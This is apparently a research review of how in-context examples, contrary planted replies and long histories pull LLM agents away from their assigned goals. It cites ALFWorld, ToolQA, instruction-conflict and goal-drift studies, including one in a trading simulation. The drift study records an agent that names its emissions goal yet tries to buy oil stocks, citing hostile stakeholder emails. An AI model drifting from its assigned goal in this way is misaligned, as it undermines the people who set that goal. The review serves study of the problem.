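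GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B scored zero in ALFWorld in every condition, even with matched examples. GPT-4o kept explaining why its previous action had failed, and the game could not parse the explanations as commands. Llama repeated incorrect actions until it ran out of steps. Newer models have had similar trouble. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports no ALFWorld scores for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both models got stuck repeating malformed commands.

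A near-zero score in this game is therefore weak evidence of what went wrong, and so is a rejected command. The game may reject a command because the agent doesn't know the right wording, copied a word from an example, or is trying to heat something that can't be heated, which would be goal substitution.

The rates of invalid commands could have helped distinguish missing know-how from goal substitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed a thought with an invalid action about 80% of the time, twice GPT-3.5-Instruct's rate. A sharp rise in these rates with mismatched examples would favour missing know-how if the extra errors were mostly failed guesses at the missing command. Valid commands belonging to the example's task would favour goal substitution. However, the researchers give only one overall rate per model and don't sort the commands by type.

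Missing know-how best explains the main collapse. This explanation follows directly from how the researchers paired the tasks, and it accounts for the recovery with one matched example. Goal substitution may also have contributed, particularly in the put-two and heat-for-put tests. Distinguishing the two explanations would require prompts that supply every command and a comparison that swaps goals and records what the agent tries to do.

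Bhambri and colleagues conclude more broadly that the models were retrieving and adapting a similar example instead of reasoning about the task. Success with matched examples is weak evidence of reasoning. According to *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026), a program can solve ALFWorld with a fixed search order and one observed fact about each container or surface. But an agent that does reason could still fail with mismatched examples if it had no way of knowing the command it needed.

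### The WebShop results

The 2025 version also reports results from WebShop, using 500 randomly chosen requests for four of the models and 50 for GPT-4-0613 and Claude. With ReAct's standard prompt, success rates ranged from 1% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct. GPT-4o reached 2%, Llama 3%, and GPT-4-0613 and Claude 4% each. ReAct originally scored 40% with Google's PaLM.

The low WebShop scores in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment probably came from something that all the prompts shared, since no model got above 8% with any version of the main prompts. The researchers suggest instead that their random sampling may have broken a similarity between the example and the requests, and they liken the scores to those with two mismatched examples in ALFWorld. This is unconvincing because ReAct's only WebShop example shows someone buying a deodorant, which can't have resembled most of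 the requests in the original experiment either. They also varied only the thoughts in WebShop, so they never compared matched with mismatched examples there.

### When imperfect examples help

In a different setting, examples that didn't fit the task did much less damage. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) had a language model explore websites and software tools and write its own demonstrations. One part of the model tried out actions, and another wrote an instruction describing them. The first part then attempted that instruction, and the process repeated until the actions matched the instruction. For each new task, the agent received the demonstrations whose instructions were most similar to its own.

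Murty and colleagues tested an agent that ran on Google's PaLM 2 and answered questions in ToolQA by calling tools such as databases and calculators. To find out what the agent gained from its demonstrations, they changed them in two ways. In one test they chose demonstrations at random. In the other they kept the relevant demonstrations but shuffled them so that each instruction appeared above a trajectory meant for a different one.

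| Demonstrations | Score on ToolQA |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| Random | 38.0 |
| Relevant but shuffled | 41.4 |
| Relevant and intact | 42.2 |

Each shuffled demonstration shows an agent doing something other than what it was told. The agent given these demonstrations did slightly better than with no examples, though it should have done worse if it had learned to pursue the wrong goal from them. Murty and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes from seeing valid sequences of actions, whatever instruction they belong to.

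Random demonstrations lowered performance by about three points, so irrelevant examples did some harm. All these differences are small compared with a fall from 57% to 7%, and a change of half a point could be chance.

When the agent in this study entered an invalid action, the software showed it the error message and let it try again, up to five times. ALFWorld responds only with "Nothing happens." Even though the agent had this extra help, good demonstrations reduced its average number of failed actions from 3.0 to 1.9 on ToolQA, and from 3.0 to 0.6 on a flight-booking task. This supports the view that agents use demonstrations partly as a manual for the interface. If so, removing demonstrations of the commands an agent needs will hurt it even when its goal is clear.

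### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the mismatched-example experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Verma and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their results can't be applied to current ones. The closest recent study uses small open models.

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, divided ALFWorld's task types into an "easy" group (put, clean and examine) and a "hard" group (heat, cool and put-two). For each new task, their software retrieved the past trajectories with the most similar task descriptions. They could restrict the search to one group, so a hard task might come with examples only of easy tasks, or the reverse. The prompt also listed the forms of all the game's commands, which removes the main flaw in the earlier experiment.

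These are the results for Ministral 3-8B with two examples, averaged over three runs.

| Current task | No examples | Examples from the other group | Examples from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (61 tasks) | 0% | 11.5% | 47.0% |
| Easy (73 tasks) | 8.2% | 39.7% | 47.3% |

In both rows, Ministral did better with mismatched examples than with none, but on hard tasks it did much worse with them than with matched ones. The agent could already see how the commands were worded, so unfamiliar wording can't explain this gap. It may not have known how to fit heating or cooling into a longer plan, or the examples may have drawn it towards simply putting things down. Ferraz and colleagues report success rates for these conditions but don't determine which explanation is right.

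The second row is more surprising, because examples of heat, cool and put-two tasks were nearly as useful for easy tasks as examples of easy tasks. Ferraz and colleagues point out that the hard tasks contain many of the steps of the easy ones, since an agent that heats an egg also has to find it and put it somewhere. By the same reasoning, heat examples should have helped GPT-3.5-Instruct with put tasks, but it failed every time. The newer figures combine three task types, so a similar failure on put tasks alone might not be visible. But they provide no evidence that an example with an extra step generally misleads an agent.

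Results varied among the other models. With two examples, Qwen 2.5-7B did about equally well on easy tasks whether the examples were mismatched (74.0%) or matched (71.2%). Ferraz and colleagues suspect that ALFWorld was in this model's training data, because it solved 30% of all tasks without examples while a closely related model solved 5%. If they are right, that earlier training may explain why mismatched examples did not hurt its performance on easy tasks. On hard tasks, it still did worse with mismatched examples (54.1%) than with matched ones (68.9%).

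Qwen 2.5-3B was the only one of these models to do worse on hard tasks with mismatched examples than with none. It solved three of the 61 tasks without examples and one when given two mismatched examples, a difference too small to be meaningful.

*Reflecting with Two Voices* (2025) gives a rare report of what an agent did after seeing unsuitable examples. The task, from a set of website tasks called Mind2Web, was to view top-rated new restaurants in Toronto and book a table for two. The agent, running on Llama 3.1-70B, had two fixed examples that didn't match the booking task. It correctly chose Toronto and a party of two, but then typed "Malaysian restaurants in Toronto" into the search box instead of clicking the button to reserve, and it never completed the booking.

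According to the paper, the agent missed the final confirmation because it followed the fixed examples' pattern of moving from page to page. The task doesn't mention Malaysian food. If one of the examples did, the agent clearly copied content from it, and perhaps pursued its goal too. But the case study doesn't quote the examples, so the model may equally have made the phrase up.

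## How a model works out which task it is doing

An agent told to cool a tomato after two examples of heating an apple can work out its task from the task line, which names the goal, and from the examples, which show what an agent did with a different goal. In one theory, the model uses both as evidence about a hidden task. Research on the internal parts of models suggests a less unified process, in which some parts copy words from the prompt and others carry over an operation. These theories predict different mistakes, so they could help explain failures that success rates alone cannot, such as the collapse in performance when the examples don't match the task.

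### Inference over tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model infers its task from the examples in a prompt in the same way that it learned to infer a document's type during training. Inferring the type improves the model's predictions because a biography, for example, usually continues as a biography. The paper calls this hidden property the document's concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the earlier lines suggest that the text is about nationalities.

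Formally, the model's prediction is an average over all possible concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As examples accumulate, the model gives more probability to the concept they share and behaves as if it had picked a task. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial text generated by simple random processes. Their proof requires each example to give more information about the concept than the model loses because the prompt joins examples in an unnatural way. They also proved that longer examples can reduce errors. If that carries over to agents, a trajectory of several hundred tokens could be much stronger evidence than a pair of words.

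The theory describes prompts that contain only examples, but it extends easily to instructions. The line "Put a cool tomato on table" is more likely to appear in a text about cooling things than in one about heating them, so it also shifts the weight given to each task.

### A toy calculation

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a model considers only two tasks, heating and cooling, and starts with even odds. Each heating example multiplies the odds of heating by 3, and the instruction to cool divides them by 50. After n examples,

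odds of heating = 3ⁿ / 50

and the probability of heating is the odds divided by one plus the odds. The last column adds a second, independent statement of the goal, which divides the odds by 50 again.

| Heating examples | Probability of heating | With a second statement of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 62% | 3% |
| 6 | 94% | 23% |

Four examples together outweigh the instruction, even though it is far stronger than any one of them. Stating the instruction a second time helps so much only because the calculation counts it as new evidence. Restating the goal usually repeats the same words, which might add almost nothing in strict Bayesian terms.

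The factor of 3 also needs a justification, because a ReAct example doesn't contradict the current task. The example's task line specifies a hot apple and its agent heats one, which fits the rule "do what the task line specifies". The example makes heating a more likely goal only if the model also gives some probability to a narrower rule, that every task in this text is a heating task. If ALFWorld's six task types were equally common, a heating example would be six times as likely under the narrow rule as under the general one.

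An example of any other type would contradict the narrow rule. This may partly explain why prompts with one example of each type did so little harm in Verma and colleagues' experiments, although those prompts also supplied the commands that mismatched pairs left out.

### Where the assumptions fail

Some evidence from real models fits the theory well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 question-and-answer examples of a persona, such as a narcissist. The models' answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as they would if evidence were adding up in log odds. For Llama-3.1-8B, a formula based on this idea predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. But a good fit to a model's outputs doesn't show that the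 model computes task probabilities internally.

In the formula, unlike in the toy calculation, each new example counts for less than the last, because Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, for instance, four heating examples would count for only as much as two do in the table, and the probability of heating would be 15% instead of 62%.

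Examples also differ in how much they reveal about the task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that identified the task, using questions such as which person goes with a company. Models were more accurate with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose, so no single multiplier would fit both kinds.

Another assumption is that the instruction and the examples contribute independently. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested something close to this with 870 word pairs and one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They told the model to interpret, say, "letter" as "mouse", and asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The average probability of the substituted word rose from 0% to 59%. Adding one ordinary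 sentence about a mouse after the instruction reversed the preference, though such sentences had almost no effect without the instruction.

This suggests that how much a piece of text affects the model depends on what else is in the prompt. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Goworek and Dubossarsky measured probabilities, and if "letter" already has a probability near zero, a sentence could make it fifty times less likely without any visible change.

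Order often makes a difference in practice, although in theory it should not, since 3 × 3 ÷ 50 is the same in any sequence. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave agents conflicting instructions in 50 scenarios involving tools and files, first as bare lines and then inside realistic text. The realistic text made OpenAI's gpt-oss models 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to obey the later line. Across all 26 combinations of model and thinking mode, however, this preference rose in 10 and fell in 6. A preference for later text would help a ReAct agent at its first step, when the current task comes after the examples.

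Another, more technical objection is that language models violate the martingale property, according to research described in *AutoElicit* (2024). Bayesian learning must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, it means that the learner's predictions shouldn't drift on average as it generates more data from them.

Xie and colleagues assumed that every example and the final question share one concept, and that the model has learned its training text perfectly. Their proof therefore doesn't cover cases where the instruction names one task and the examples show another. The toy calculation shows that many weak pieces of evidence could together outweigh a strong one, but it can't be used to estimate how often an agent will heat the tomato.

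### Copying words and carrying over tasks

Language models process text through layers of attention heads, small components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that together complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the prompt, and A has just appeared again, the pair makes B more likely. It works like this:

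1. At each token, the head in the earlier layer stores which token came just before. The token "microwave" in "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" therefore carries a record that it followed "with".
2. The agent later writes "cool tomato 1 with".
3. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, matches the new "with" to that record and attends to "microwave".
4. It raises the probability that "microwave" comes next.

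If nothing else in the model overrides this, the agent enters "cool tomato 1 with microwave 1". An agent that didn't know what a fridge is for might enter the same command, so a copied word can look like missing knowledge. Induction heads could also make the agent pick up an apple, which would be copied from the example too. In both cases of copying, the agent might still be trying to cool something.

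A function vector is a different mechanism, a pattern of activity that represents an operation, such as turning a country into its capital, separately from any particular country. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) explain how researchers find the attention heads that produce it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Researchers record a head's average output over many prompts that demonstrate one task. Then they shuffle the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. Task vectors are similar, but are taken from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

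An agent that carried over the example's operation would output "heat tomato 1 with microwave 1", applying the example's verb to the current object, and this would count as goal substitution. Whether an agent reuses the example's verb or only its nouns could therefore be a clue to the mechanism, though an induction head could also copy the word "heat".

The two mechanisms are related, and both depend on the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the most influential heads attend mainly to the examples' answers, much as induction heads might, but that several of them don't copy repeated sequences of random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little overlap between the two kinds of head. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both.

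They then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. Disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, at least in models above a billion parameters. Some function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

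These results suggest that when an example leads a model astray, the model is at least as likely to be carrying over the example's operation as copying its words. But the tasks were very simple, such as putting a verb into the past tense, and the examples always showed the same task as the question. The study did not test whether a function vector for heating still affects the model after an instruction to cool, or over forty steps of a household task.

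In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built prompts in which copying a pattern from the examples gives a different answer from doing the task. In one, three worked sums had the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the next question was 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of the correct 8. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of such questions right at one point in its training, none shortly afterwards, and 82% soon after that, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A 7-billion-parameter version copied patterns more often.

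Wen and colleagues suggest that induction heads and function vectors compete, but they measured the models' answers rather than the heads themselves. They also tested models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The sudden swings still show that a model able to do the task can instead follow a surface pattern in the same prompt.

### Two interpretability studies from 2026

The task in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* is closer to exploring a room than Yin and Steinhardt's tasks were, because the model had to learn the layout of a small world from observations. The researchers assigned a fruit to each point on a grid and gave the model a list of the fruits met on a random walk. They also gave it a few pairs of fruits that showed a move of two steps to the right. The model then had to make the same move from another fruit.

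Models did poorly without demonstrations and better with up to 32, even though each demonstration used a different arrangement of fruit. The researchers could read a map of the grid from the models' internal activity equally well with and without demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations did not help the models build it. Instead, the demonstrations moved the map to a different part of the internal representation and made predictions depend on it more. Erasing the map hurt performance more, relative to erasing unrelated information, when the prompt contained demonstrations.

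In the middle and later layers, the demonstrations also shifted attention away from the fruit pairs that specified the task and towards the random walk. Every demonstration had the same goal as the final question, and accuracy went up, so this shift does not show that the model lost track of its goal. The study is more about how models use a layout than about how they work out what to do with it. Demonstrations that moved two steps left, followed by a question about moving right, would have tested competing goals.

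Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry the pull of an irrelevant number. They placed a sentence about a slot machine before a factual question with nine possible answers. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the slot machine might show 15 or 49. In control prompts, a row of Xs replaced the number. Owusu and colleagues measured the effect as the change in

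m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor's answer

where the scores are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. In all four models, from the Qwen and Llama families, the irrelevant number lowered m on average.

The researchers then ranked internal components, and the connections between them, by their contribution to this change. They kept the top-ranked ones' activity from the control run and replaced everything else with activity from the run with the number. On a scale where 1 means that small circuits restore the whole difference, the best method based on connections scored above 0.91 for every model, while methods based on whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. The effect therefore seems to lie more in pathways through the network than in a few biased components. These pathways were much the same for low and high numbers.

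Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left the anchoring effect in roughly the same layers but changed which connections mattered most. In three of the four comparisons, the tuned model's estimates moved further towards the irrelevant number than the original model's did.

The model answered with a single letter, whereas an agent's goal has to guide dozens of commands. No one has shown that the same pathways are involved in both.

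### When instructions and examples conflict

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the prompt and what a model learned in training from conflicts between different parts of the prompt. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gives an example of the first kind. Two false equations, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, come before the question 8 − 3. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, reading the minus sign as a plus, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5.

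GPT-3.5 could work out the rule, because it answered 11 when Chang replaced the minus sign with an unfamiliar symbol. The usual meaning of the minus sign apparently outweighed two examples. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 followed the new meaning in 88% of problems of this type, up from 35% with two. When Chang used examples that fitted more than one rule (33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20), GPT-4 and Claude added the numbers in 15 − 8 to get 23, while the other two models subtracted and multiplied by ten to get 70.

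These results fit the idea that a model treats examples as evidence and weighs them against its prior expectations. They are weaker evidence that examples mislead models, because the prompt contained no instruction to do ordinary subtraction, and someone who writes two such sums may well want the answer 11.

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which the examples contradicted an explicit instruction. For instance, a user asked the model to answer every question with "USA", but the conversation then contained up to 50 replies of "EU" that the researchers had written in the model's name. Some tests used fixed phrases like these, and others needed varied answers, such as translations into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over conversations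 of different lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

Nine of the 13 models followed the instruction half the time or less after three or fewer contrary replies with fixed phrases, compared with only three models on varied tasks. Scores on a test of hard science questions, used as a measure of general ability, did not significantly predict which models kept following the instruction.

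The researchers investigated why varied tasks were easier. Asking the model to classify each question in one word, which requires reading it, barely helped. Asking for a few sentences on a set topic, regardless of the question, helped a lot. Varied answers therefore seem to help a model more than engaging with the question does, perhaps because they give induction heads less to copy. ALFWorld commands are short and repetitive, which might make them relatively fragile, but an agent's thoughts are more varied.

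The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat true or helpful-sounding phrases 87% of the time, but only 6% of the time when told to repeat their opposites. In the toy calculation, this corresponds to uneven starting odds.

These rates may not apply directly to agents. The contrary replies came after the instruction and appeared to be the model's own, so each one looked like a precedent for ignoring the user. In a ReAct prompt, the examples come first, under a label, and each follows its own task line. That should make it easier for the model to separate the current goal from the examples' goals.

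### How training and reasoning change the result

Camassa and Shiller also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at three stages of its training as an assistant. After learning only from sample answers, it followed the instruction 4% of the time on both kinds of task. Training it further on which of two answers people would prefer raised this to 11% for fixed phrases and 22% for varied tasks. A last stage of reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check, did not raise either rate further. The pattern may not hold for other model families, but it shows that resistance to contrary examples depends on how a model is trained.

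Letting a model reason before it answers made a much larger difference. On varied tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. With fixed phrases, Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68%. Many agents now run on reasoning models, so results from older models without reasoning, including those in the ALFWorld mismatch experiments, may overstate the problem today.

Reasoning can also lead a model to follow the examples instead of the request. In one case, a user had asked Hermes-4 for translations into Russian, but 43 earlier replies were in French. Its reasoning noted the conflict several times, but concluded that the user had probably made a mistake and wanted French, so it answered in French. This resembles Xie and colleagues' theory, because the model treated the examples as evidence of what the user meant. In another case, Hermes-4 reasoned that every answer from then on should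 be "USA" but then answered "EU", which looks more like copying. A few selected transcripts can't show how common either failure is.

Asking a model to predict its next answer had inconsistent effects. It raised GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction from 10% to 33% but cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%. The predictions were also poor for Llama 3.3, the model that followed the instruction most often. It predicted that it would do so 14% of the time, but the actual rate was 93%.

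Telling models in advance that someone else had written the earlier replies helped five of the six models tested, raising Gemma-3 12B from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute the drop to small-sample noise, but with 15 trials at each conversation length, a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. The warning stated what the earlier replies would contain, so it may have drawn Llama's attention to the answer it was supposed to avoid.

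## Whether long prompts make it worse

Camassa and Shiller found that even in a short prompt, a few contrary example replies can override an instruction. Agents' prompts grow much longer than that, but lengthening a prompt changes several things at once, not all of which involve examples, so failures late in a run are hard to attribute to length alone.

### Three things that grow together

As an agent works, its prompt gets longer, and the statement of its goal gets further from the next action. Similar actions accumulate in the prompt and form repeated patterns. The model also has more text to search for anything it needs, including the goal.

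If the distance between the goal and the next action causes the problem, any text between them should weaken the goal, even gibberish. The agent would tend to forget its task without adopting another particular goal. If repetition is the cause, content should matter more than length. Ten examples of heating should make an agent with a cooling task more likely to go to the microwave, but ten examples of cooling should not. If the total amount of text is the cause, performance should fall regardless of where the extra text goes or what it is about.

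| Change to a cooling task's prompt | If distance matters | If repetition matters | If total text matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add gibberish after the goal | Worse | Little change | Worse |
| Add gibberish before the goal | Little change | Little change | Worse |
| Add heating examples before the goal | Little change | More heating | Errors of all kinds |
| Add cooling examples before the goal | Little change | Better, if anything | Worse |

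In a ReAct prompt, the examples come before the task, so adding more of them doesn't put more text between the goal and the next action; only the agent's own history does. Distance from the goal is therefore a poor explanation for the collapse in Verma and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments. The total amount of text also explains it poorly, because the matched and mismatched prompts each had two examples of broadly similar length. Rozanov and Rei report success rates by number of steps, but these can't distinguish between the three explanations, since tasks that take more steps are usually harder.

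### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate distance from repetition. They had each agent run a simulated investment fund with a goal set in its system prompt, the instructions that open the conversation. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent received news and growth forecasts, looked up companies' emissions, and bought or sold stocks. The fast-growing companies had high emissions and the slow-growing ones had negative emissions, so no purchase could serve both profit and the climate.

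The main drift score compares how much of its available money an agent invested in line with its assigned goal, with and without a source of drift:

drift through actions = share invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test

The baseline agent started with an empty history and no pressure to change course. If it put 80% of its money into suitable stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the score is 0.2. Negative scores count as zero, and the researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio was in stocks the agent should have sold.

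The researchers tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one experiment, the agent received emails and news stories over 30 quarters that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one nearly eliminated the drift.

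That stronger wording was not enough in another experiment, which required the agent to change goals. The system prompt told it to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters, or about 2,900 to 91,000 tokens on average. The researchers then scored the next ten quarters.

Longer profit phases led to more drift, but the models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without hostile emails. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through actions, and at worst it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks. Failing to sell was also the more common problem in the other models. Adding the emails and news stories increased drift.

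This experiment resembles a prompt with mismatched examples, because the context contains many quarters of trading for profit by the time the agent has to start trading for the climate. But the agent made those trades itself, and they were correct at the time. The agent also had to check the fund's value to find out when to switch, so some agents may not have noticed that it was time.

At least one agent knew that the switch had happened. In a transcript from a run with hostile messages, the agent referred to its emissions goal but still tried to put half its money into two oil companies. Both trades failed because the stocks were not on sale that quarter. To explain its choice, the agent cited the stakeholder pressure in the messages rather than its earlier trades.

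For each model, all 20 runs also continued from the same recorded profit phase, so they show how much the agent's later behaviour varied but not how much a different history would have changed it.

### Gibberish in place of trades

To test the effect of distance between the goal and the next action, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one user message that repeated a single token until it was as long as the original. They kept the hostile emails and news in the scored phase. Drift was much lower than after real trading and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. The filler matched profit phases of up to 32 quarters, or about 39,000 tokens, so a gap of that size did little harm by itself.

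To test repetition, the researchers restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results with a sentence of random strings, so the prompt contained a long record of the agent answering sensible messages with nonsense. Drift rose as the nonsense replies accumulated, and the models that had drifted most after real trading tended to be the most affected.

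Arike and colleagues therefore favour pattern matching over distance as the explanation, though they call the second experiment only suggestive. They compared each model's drift after nonsense with its drift after real trading, at five lengths of the profit phase. For the three models that drifted enough to compare, the six correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one did.

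The nonsense replies did not demonstrate another goal, which is a more serious problem for example anchoring. An agent that copied them would output more nonsense and buy nothing, which would give it the maximum drift score. The experiment suggests that models imitate the form of earlier replies, but it can't show that they adopt the goal behind them.

The single-token message is also a weak test of whether the total amount of text matters, because a model can easily ignore the same token repeated thousands of times. Real trading records contain prices, company names and plans that might distract it. A better test would compare two equally long trading histories, one from an agent pursuing profit and one from an agent pursuing low emissions.

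The experiment with hostile messages and the stronger prompt comes closest to the missing condition. For 30 quarters, the agents' own trades mostly fitted their assigned goal, and the agents drifted very little even as the history grew. A long record of goal-consistent behaviour apparently did little harm, although these agents never had to change their behaviour.

Arike and colleagues also erased the history at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio intact. Neither drift score then rose significantly with the length of the phase, which rules out the larger portfolio as the main cause. The result doesn't show which feature of the history mattered, because erasing the history removes the distance, the repeated trades and the extra text together. They also found limited evidence that one agent can pick up drift from another's history.

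### When hundreds of examples help

Adding suitable examples often helps, as we would expect if repetition gives examples their influence. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 8,192 examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), and the best number depended on the task.

| Task | Result of adding examples |
|---|---|
| Planning deliveries by truck and aeroplane | Success rose from 42% to 62% |
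| Translating English into Bemba | 997 examples scored 15.3 points higher than one |
| Competition mathematics | Rose until about 125 examples, then fell |
| Graduate-level science questions | Rose until 125 examples, lower at 250 |
| Summarising news | Rose until 50 examples, then fell |

The researchers could not fully explain the declines, but prompt length alone doesn't account for the mathematics results. When they replaced the human-written solutions in the examples with correct ones written by the model, accuracy levelled off at around 25 examples and did not drop significantly, even with hundreds more.

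Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether examples could override a habit from training. In a task about the tone of financial news, they rotated the labels so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". With few examples, the model did much worse than with the normal labels, but with many it did almost as well. Many examples can therefore override strong expectations, which helps if the user wants the new labels. This could do harm if the examples showed the wrong goal, but they did not test that.

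In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) found that much smaller numbers of examples could be too many. They asked seven models to sort software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program must do, and non-functional ones, such as speed and security. Each prompt included up to 160 examples, and choosing those worded most like the requirement being sorted usually gave the best results.

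On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start. With more categories to choose from, the two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B got sharply worse, the GPT models held fairly steady, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples.

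The requirements in the larger dataset average about 15 words, so a prompt with 160 of them contains roughly 2,400 words plus labels. That is a small fraction of GPT-4o's context window, so length alone is unlikely to explain the decline. Because the software ranked examples by similarity, each one it added was a poorer match than the last. Some of the decline may therefore have come from worse examples rather than from having more of them.

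### Why the results disagree

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) reports tests of 12 models on 21 tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of examples. Performance on classification and summarising improved as the prompts grew, but performance on translation and reasoning showed no clear trend.

To find out how models used the examples, the researchers removed the 10% most similar to the question and, in a separate test, the 10% least similar. They divided the score without the least similar examples by the score without the most similar ones. A ratio well above one means the model relied on close matches. Ratios were high for classification tasks and close to one for mathematics and summarising.

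Extra examples are especially useful in classification because each might closely match the question or introduce a new category. One of Zou and colleagues' tasks had 150 categories, while Tang and colleagues' main task had only two, so a few examples could cover both and leave less for the rest to add. This doesn't fully explain the benefit, since more examples also improved summarising without relying on close matches. The model matters too. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained a lot from translation examples in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, but Zou and colleagues, who used mostly open models, found no consistent gain.

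Changing the examples in a prompt can also do harm, even if no more are added. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only the examples' inputs, and every example remained a correct case of the same task. The changes could still lower accuracy substantially, especially with smaller models, harder tasks or more changed examples.

For reasoning problems, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that choosing examples close in meaning to the question doesn't work well, and that the order of the examples affects the results. Similar examples can also mislead an agent in ALFWorld, where an example whose task differs from the current one by a single adjective can lead the agent to the wrong appliance.

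The examples in all of these studies showed the task the model had to do, or a very similar one. They gave the model no rival goal, so a falling score can't be evidence of goal substitution.

### Long demonstrations for agents

In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with agents. They showed models recordings of experts playing chess, tic-tac-toe and an Atari game, solving crosswords, crossing a grid to reach a target, and controlling a simulated cheetah. The prompts contained up to 512 complete episodes and up to a million tokens. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 series, several versions of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested with only one demonstration.

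In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference. Models almost always lost at chess, even against a deliberately weakened program, however many expert games they saw. But o1-mini and o1-preview played tic-tac-toe as well as the expert after seeing 256 demonstrations. In the cheetah task, one demonstration helped nearly every model, but more than two made them worse.

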